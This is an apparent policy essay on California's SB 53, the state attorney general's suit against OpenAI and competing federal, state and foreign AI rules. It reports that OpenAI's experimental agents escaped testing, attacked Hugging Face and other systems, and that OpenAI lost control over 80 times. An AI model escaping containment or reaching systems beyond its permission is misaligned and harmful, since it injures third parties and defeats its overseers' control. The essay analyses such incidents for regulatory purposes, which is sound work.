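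Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a developer must first decide whether an incident shows deception or greater risk before it has to file a report, when officials often need the report to judge either question. They would make thefts of models and losses of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, and let an agency refine the list of reportable incidents by regulation. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general some power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature removed that power and narrowed "certain categories" of incident to those that cause harm. If loss of control was one of those categories, an earlier draft would have required OpenAI to report the attack.

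The missing report would have added little to public knowledge of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI published its first account five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, faster than SB 53's usual deadline and in more detail than the law requires. The narrow definition is a bigger problem when a developer has not made an incident public.

### The state's defence of a narrow law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the state had not meant SB 53 to cover every security problem at an AI developer. Snow's view does not bind a court, but it shows developers how the office that receives the reports interprets the law.

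The spokesperson's point holds for ordinary security problems, such as a thief tricking an AI company's employee into revealing a password. Reports of that kind could easily overwhelm an office with two positions for SB 53. But a model that leaves its developer's test and attacks a third party is the kind of event people had in mind when they asked for a frontier AI law. The legislature's findings list both hacking by AI and loss of control as reasons for passing the law.

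Governor Newsom's office offered a different defence, saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only three definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", all of which concern who the law applies to. The one definition that failed in 2026, "critical safety incident", has no scheduled review.

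State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong and that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom to produce a bill Newsom would sign. He added that the work was not finished.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, was less satisfied. She told the August hearing that when SB 53 passed, it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for an incident report. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said.

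Her doubt is hard for anyone outside the state government to settle. Outsiders can look for a company's framework and transparency reports on its website, but they cannot tell whether a developer has sent its quarterly risk summaries, or whether an absence of incident reports would mean that nothing reportable had happened. The yearly summary from Cal OES will help only a little, because it will combine the figures for all developers.

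Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so their laws would not have covered them.

OpenAI asked the legislature in August to strengthen SB 53, and in September it backed four other California bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes them as covering independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats. The first two descriptions match SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed that month. As the newspaper describes them,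 none of the four would change which incidents a developer must report.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in early September. He told Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (quoted in Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also said he was watching whether the wider industry obeyed state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, all of them general laws. A coalition of attorneys general from other states was also asking OpenAI for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

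OpenAI had already allowed one outside investigation, but on restrictive terms. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Those limits excluded much of what a prosecutor would want to know, especially what OpenAI's managers knew and when.

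On September 30, Bonta served a subpoena, whose scope does not depend on a company's consent. On November 16, 47 days later, he sued OpenAI's nonprofit parent and the public benefit corporation that runs the business in San Francisco Superior Court.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims against OpenAI. The first is that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control while it knew, or had reason to know, that its safeguards were inadequate. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers violations of rights the whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a town's air. The alleged nuisance is the danger that OpenAI's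 experiments pose to anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

According to the state, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing, then ignored or missed signs over several weeks that the models had escaped. The company learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. The complaint also lists other victims, including a foreign government's health database. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) describes two more. The state alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki.

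The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also says that OpenAI refused to give details of the rest and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

These allegations are unproven. The stonewalling claim is also hard to judge, because lawyers often negotiate for months over what a subpoena covers, and OpenAI had less than seven weeks. But the lawsuit gives the state a better way to get the documents, since a judge can now set deadlines and punish delay.

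The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could still count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, because California courts let the state base an unfair competition claim on the breach of almost any other law. Bonta already accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of the company's published framework.

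The state had another specialised tool, the 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring, which included security commitments. The title page does not cite a breach of that agreement either. Bonta may have chosen the general laws because they don't require him to show that an incident was reportable, or to argue about whether it increased the risk of a catastrophe.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone of the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major developers had found. He pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. His reply is fair about the underlying problem, since Anthropic and Meta have had incidents too, but it doesn't address the allegations specific to OpenAI, about misleading assurances and withheld documents.

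In his weekly newsletter of November 22, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and ignored red flags, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### How much the case could cost OpenAI

The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would be at most $400,000. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report each loss of control, and OpenAI had reported none, the maximum under SB 53 would have been $80 million.

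That comparison understates the general law's strength, because courts have considerable freedom to decide what counts as one violation. If each of the 17,000 edits to DseWiki counted separately, the maximum would be $42.5 million per defendant. When a company misleads the public, courts can count each misleading communication. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for the deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per violation. OpenAI has far more users than that product had patients, so the number of violations could be larger, though a judge could reduce a total that seemed disproportionate to the wrong.

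The orders Bonta is seeking could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. He is asking the court to make the company stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return any money it obtained improperly and give up the profits from its violations. An order that restricted how OpenAI tests new models might delay a release by weeks. Such an order would raise F, the size of the penalty in the earlier condition for deterrence, well above anything in SB 53.

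An order of this kind would also be hard to write. A judge would have to specify what counts as adequate monitoring of a model that does not yet exist, probably with help from experts hired by the two sides. The order would have to be precise enough for OpenAI to know what it had to do, but precise wording could be out of date before the trial ended.

### Whether SB 1047 would have caught the attack

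Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have required a report of the attack, because the bill's definition of an incident did not depend on deception or injuries.

However, the earlier bill shared a weakness with SB 53. An incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass deaths. OpenAI could have argued, as it could under SB 53, that a break-in at Hugging Face did not meet this test. The argument would have been weaker under the earlier bill because the other conditions were easier to meet.

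SB 1047's ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk might not have prevented the attack, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI's models were under evaluation. The bill's yearly outside audits and security requirements had a better chance of preventing it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have begun by now. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years.

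An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was flawed or not watched closely enough, but might also have approved it. OpenAI's own security staff had presumably thought the environment adequate, and in 2026 there were no settled standards for containing a model that was good at hacking. SB 1047 would probably have forced a report, but it is less certain that it would have stopped the attack.

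### General law or a special statute

On the evidence of summer and autumn 2026 alone, the general laws appear far more effective than the frontier AI law. Bonta used his ordinary powers to learn of more than 80 losses of control, while the special reporting system did not require a report of the most famous one. The general laws also had no threshold for computing power or revenue, and no list of qualifying incidents that a developer could read narrowly.

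The legislature seems to have expected SB 53 to work together with other laws. SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, so OpenAI cannot argue that complying with SB 53 satisfies the rest of California law.

General laws also have serious drawbacks. They give a developer little idea in advance of what it must do, and public nuisance is especially unpredictable. In California, a public nuisance case that local governments began against lead paint makers in 2000 ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. But the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, holding that the doctrine did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI concerns the company's own conduct rather than a customer's use of its product, which should help the state. Even so, if the case took 19 years, as the lead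 paint case did, the model at issue would be obsolete long before it ended.

Relying on investigations also rewards companies for staying silent. Arnold and Llerena warn that when disclosure is voluntary, a company that gives details attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. OpenAI's account of Hugging Face and its admission about the 80 incidents now appear in a complaint against it. Another developer could decide to keep fewer records or volunteer less. A broad reporting duty would reduce that temptation, because every developer would have to report the same things.

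SB 53 may also make general law easier to enforce. A deception case requires a promise to compare with the facts, and SB 53 makes every large developer publish promises about testing and security. Bonta's case against OpenAI relies heavily on such assurances. But developers may respond by promising less. The statute leaves the content of the framework largely to them, so a company could lawfully replace "we monitor all tests" with a statement that nobody could hold it to.

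General law mattered more than SB 53 in the first year, mainly because SB 53 was so narrow. If it had covered losses of control that caused no injury, the state could have learned many of the same facts months earlier and without a subpoena, though Cal OES would still have needed someone to read the reports.

### Whether suing after the attack makes the state credible

The lawsuit is evidence that California will enforce its rules even when doing so could harm its own interests. Bonta sued one of the state's best-known employers less than four months after the company disclosed the attack. Nevada took longer than that to fine Wynn, even after federal prosecutors had done the investigative work. Bonta also sued when the state budget depended heavily on the AI boom, and he had himself negotiated OpenAI's promise to stay in the state.

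In its complaint, California explains why enforcing the law need not be self-defeating. It describes itself as a global hub for technology and argues that AI can deliver its benefits only if developers build it safely. Nevada made the same argument for strict regulation of casinos. The argument implies that California sees a gain in reputation from enforcement, as well as a risk of driving a company away.

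However, the threat of enforcement appears to have had little effect before July. On the state's account, OpenAI continued its experiments despite repeated warning signs. It would presumably have tested more carefully if it had expected California to punish careless testing. The safeguards it added afterwards are weak evidence that the lawsuit had an effect, because the company announced many of them before Bonta filed it. Embarrassment and the fear of another attack are enough to explain the safeguards.

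The Hugging Face attack was also an unusually easy case to bring. The attack was famous, the company had admitted the basic facts, and other states were asking questions. Doing nothing would have hurt an elected attorney general politically. Other developers could reasonably infer that California will sue over an incident that makes headlines worldwide. They have learned much less about what it would do if a company departed from its safety framework and no outsider noticed.

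The harm had already happened by November, but the state is also suing to prevent future harm. If OpenAI is still running experiments that could get out, an order to contain them could prevent future attacks, which gives the state a reason to see the case through. This partly solves the problem of time inconsistency, in which a government loses its reason to punish once the damage is done.

How the case ends will affect credibility more than the filing did. If the state wins an order that outsiders can check, with full disclosure of the 80 incidents, other developers will have to take its threats seriously. If it settled for a modest sum and a promise to do better, they would conclude that they could withstand a public dispute with the attorney general. A much smaller case might be more informative than either outcome. If California fined a large developer for failing to send Cal OES a quarterly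 risk summary, the penalty would be trivial and few voters would notice, but every developer's lawyers would learn that state officials were reading the filings.

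## Other governments as rivals and checks

During SB 53's first year, California was one of several governments trying to control the rules for the same few companies. The European Union sets conditions for selling models there, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and the Trump administration wants federal law to replace the states' rules. Other governments can help a host jurisdiction by acting when it hesitates or by leaving firms with no laxer place to go, but they can also stop it from acting.

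Congress can override state law through preemption. Fear of stricter federal rules may have restrained Delaware and Nevada, but since 2025 the federal government has mostly threatened to replace state AI laws with lighter ones, so a strict state law is now more likely to provoke federal action than to prevent it.

### The campaign against state AI laws

In mid-2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, and supporters later offered five as a compromise. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen had estimated the proposal would block at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars.

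President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Overriding a state statute takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

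Colorado narrowed its AI law before any court had ruled on its validity. The 2024 law required safeguards against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the challenge. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it entirely three days later, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which EPIC said dropped many safety and testing requirements. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

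In Utah, the White House influenced a bill without going to court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The administration sent a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill. Neither state had as much at stake as California, which kept SB 53, but both cases show that a threat from a larger government can weaken a state's rules before anyone tests whether the threat has a legal basis.

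### What the bills in Congress would do

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would apply duties similar to SB 53's nationwide and add outside audits every six months. In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years.

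The draft would have closed the gap in SB 53 that left the Hugging Face attack uncovered. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require death, injury or property loss. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report losing control of its models, although the draft left out SB 53's separate category for models that deceive their developers.

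*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), by a lawyer who studies AI regulation, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but concludes that it would do more harm than good as written. The problem is the phrase "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption law has used. Courts might apply it to any law that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model. The draft could then preempt Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps some states' child-safety rules for chatbots.

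Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the idea in July with the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt existing laws.

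The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

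Anthropic was circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures, but it would let an official act first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's bill would make the government prove its case to a court before acting. This difference is important because a model can copy itself or attack other systems within hours.

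*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft AI bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the section on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that some of its newer ideas were not ready to become legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

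Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. No state could enforce this wait alone, because a developer could move the work elsewhere. But an essay commits Anthropic to less than a bill does, and a month earlier its lobbyists were offering Congress something weaker.

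| Proposal | What states could no longer do | How the federal government could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforce most AI-specific laws, for ten years | No new power |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Ask a court for an injunction after a violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |
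| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Enforce some AI laws, with the wording under revision | Prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protected people more than the federal one. Trahan's office released only a summary, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service).

At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and SB 53 was still in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard but not an end to differing state laws. Trump can veto a bill that he thinks leaves the states too much power, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

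### Federal control or a state backstop

The federal government has more reason than California to take harm seriously, because it answers to every American and developers can't escape its rules by moving to Texas. Similar reasons probably explain why federal bank examiners were stricter than state ones.

The federal government also has more expertise. Its security agencies can test whether a model would help attack a power grid, and may have secret intelligence about who would try. Bullock puts more weight on rule-making, which federal agencies do far more often than states. SB 53 allows a developer to publish a vague framework as long as it covers the required topics, and xAI's is "barebones". The June draft would have allowed the Commerce Department to set a minimum quality for these documents.

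The case for a single set of rules is weaker. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of digital rules is costly and confusing. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, made a similar argument at a debate on December 1, citing laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such conflicts are a real problem for websites, but the three frontier AI laws impose nearly identical main duties and apply to only a few wealthy companies.

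A stronger objection to federal control is that Congress might pass one modest law and then leave it alone for a decade. As of mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States have been quicker. If Congress overrode state laws in 2027 and better evidence of danger appeared in 2028, there might be no one able to respond in time. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks, but still objected to a three-year override at the December debate because "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

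Federal control also depends on who runs the agency. Bullock describes Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce at the time, as generally sceptical of AI safety concerns. The power to issue emergency orders has little effect if the secretary doesn't want to use it. And if Washington makes all the rules, an industry that wants weak ones has to persuade only one government.

Preemption could also leave a gap in oversight if it takes effect too early. ARI, an advocacy group, pointed out that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, but a market of licensed auditors would take years to develop. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

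The FRONTIER Act would leave states some role. It would let their attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue for federal penalties, and it would preserve state laws of general application. California could still bring a case like its November suit against OpenAI, which rests on unfair competition and public nuisance law. This division of work seems better than either extreme, because the federal government would write the technical rules but could not prevent enforcement by doing nothing.

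Floor preemption would leave the states more room, but a court would have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one. Suppose a state requires incident reports within three days but no audits, while the federal law requires audits and reports within 15 days. The state law is stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying that the laws be compared one duty at a time, so that the state's three-day deadline would stand.

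### The California effect

Strict rules can spread without a higher government imposing them. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", the opposite of the "Delaware effect" that William Cary had described. California began to limit car exhaust in the 1960s. Congress let it keep stricter standards than the rest of the country, and later let other states adopt them instead of the federal ones. Carmakers built cleaner cars so they could sell in California. Once they had paid to do so, they had less reason to resist the same standards elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to roughly California's level.

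The effect depends on a large market and on a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several. It also helps if firms that already comply want the rule to bind their competitors, as OpenAI may have when it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

One government's rules for frontier AI can benefit people elsewhere in some ways. A developer trains a model once for the whole world, so a test that one government requires before release benefits users everywhere. A safety framework published to comply with California's rules can be read in any country. But developers can easily offer different versions of a model in different places, or delay its release in one of them. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the European Union a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation there.

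Vogel's example depended on federal permission, which Washington can withdraw. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling California's permission to enforce three of its vehicle rules, including one that would have phased out sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. California sued. A carmaker that had planned around the state's standards then had to guess whether they would survive, which weakened their effect even before a court ruled.

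### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe to keep technical documents, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

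Since August 2026 the Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The Commission can also demand access to a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

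On paper, the EU's AI Act is much stronger than anything in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 to explain how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act, but the Commission has to do more work to show that they have broken it.

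Europe has little to lose if a developer leaves San Francisco, so the exit threat that worries California hardly affects it. Europe worries instead that companies will keep their best products out of its market. The companies' host government, the United States, can also retaliate on their behalf. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought unfair to American technology companies.

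The EU AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. The experimental models that attacked Hugging Face were not on the market, so European officials had much less authority over that test than California officials did.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same basic structure as SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three are now law. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

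| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audits | None | None | Required for large developers |
| Filings on ownership | None | Required for large developers | Required for large developers |
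| Power to write detailed rules | Yearly recommendations to the legislature on some definitions | Some, held by the Department of Financial Services | None explicit |

Illinois is the only one of the three to require the audits that California's legislature removed from SB 53. But developers choose and pay their auditors, and the law requires only that auditors be competent and follow accepted standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did, and thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to prevent this. Even a weak audit could be useful, because if an auditor approved a test environment that later failed, victims could use the report in court, and the auditor might be liable too.

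Copying can also make laws weaker. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's new law. The changes removed the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million. This was a California effect in reverse, because a host state's lighter law became the model for weakening a stricter bill elsewhere.

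CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern among state bills generally. The strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. The states' experiments have been less independent than the number of laws suggests, and all three frontier laws missed the Hugging Face attack for the same reason.

Because New York and Illinois have copied SB 53, the law gives developers very little reason to leave California. A developer that moves to Texas must still meet nearly the same duties to do business in those two states.

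Illinois may also be more willing to enforce. In the earlier example, enforcement would prevent $1 billion of harm spread evenly across the United States. Illinois has about 3.7% of the population, so its residents would gain about $37 million. California's residents would gain $120 million, but the state would also risk $100 million from the firm's possible exit, leaving a net gain of $20 million. On these numbers, Illinois would gain almost twice as much as California from enforcement, even though it has a third as many people, because it has almost nothing to lose if the firm moves.

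But the case would cost Illinois more, because the witnesses and documents are elsewhere. Each state might also wait for another to pay for the investigation. New York and Illinois can probably be most useful by demanding information that California doesn't, such as a report within three days, and sharing it.

### How far a state's law can reach

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long held that this power implicitly limits state laws even where Congress has not legislated. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. In his executive order, Trump told the new task force to use this argument against state AI laws.

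In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers raised nearly all the pigs in other states. The Court refused to strike down the law just because it had large effects elsewhere. The ruling should help New York and Illinois when they set conditions for models that companies offer to their residents.

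In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), by contrast, the Court had struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because a federal law on slaughterhouses overrode state rules. California could not get around that law by regulating the sale of the meat instead of the slaughter. A state's power over distant companies is therefore fairly secure as long as Congress doesn't legislate on the subject, but could disappear quickly if it does.

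The pork ruling would help New York less with a model that a developer uses only inside its San Francisco offices, because the developer doesn't sell that model in New York. California can more easily defend a rule about the model, since the work happens there. This legal advantage is particularly valuable to a host because the most dangerous models may be ones that companies haven't released.

### The United States as a host to the world

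The federal government can check California, but no government has the same authority over the United States. If a harm were spread evenly across the world's population, the United States would bear only about 4% of it.

The country also depends on the industry. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 elections, and Smith links the fall to the prospect of a Democratic Congress. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, but any president would hesitate before causing another fall of that size. Washington has less reason than California to fear that developers will move away. It worries more that strict rules would let Chinese developers overtake American ones, which would threaten its military advantage as well as its economy.

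Military dependence gives the government a reason to control developers that has little to do with public safety. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the company's AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes the dispute.

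The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, because an army can't safely rely on a system whose maker might change or restrict it during an operation. A democratic argument also supports the government's side, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service. Anthropic replied that the designation punished it for stating its views, and that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else.

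Federal courts split over the designations. In August 2026 a court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting the argument about the company's influence over its models. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

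Even if the Pentagon was right about the risk, the case makes safety regulation harder. A developer that expects trouble with the government whatever it does has less reason to comply with safety rules. It may also suspect that a future order to suspend a model is really about a contract. The designation resulted from an attempt to limit dangerous uses of a model, so other developers may decide that setting such limits would cost them money.

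Bullock criticises the government for cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June using powers not designed for AI, with no due process for the company. The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this by making its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders and give the government a clearer power to act. But an official could still use export controls or a supply-chain designation by giving a different reason, so the clause would probably not have prevented the Pentagon dispute.

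### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

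The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement. Its members include the United States and China, so the main host governments would negotiate with countries that mostly use the technology, such as Australia and Brazil. A duty to disclose incidents would have helped Australia, which waited 84 days to hear about the attack on its Medicare portal. But the G20 works by consensus and has no court or power to fine anyone, and the United States has no obvious reason to accept outside limits on an industry it depends on. If Washington refused, California could not join by itself, because the Constitution requires a state to get Congress's consent before making an agreement with a foreign power.

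The other members would have more leverage if they made the compact a condition of selling in their markets. A developer can ignore a declaration, but losing customers in Europe, India, Japan and Brazil at once would be expensive. The members would have to stay united when the United States threatened tariffs, which would be hardest for the countries that export the most to it.

Britain also hosts Google DeepMind, but has not yet bound the company by the kind of rules it wants other hosts to impose on their developers. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A law in Britain alone might send DeepMind's work to California, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. But every other host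 can make the same argument, and Britain would be better placed to ask them to require incident reporting if it already required it at home.
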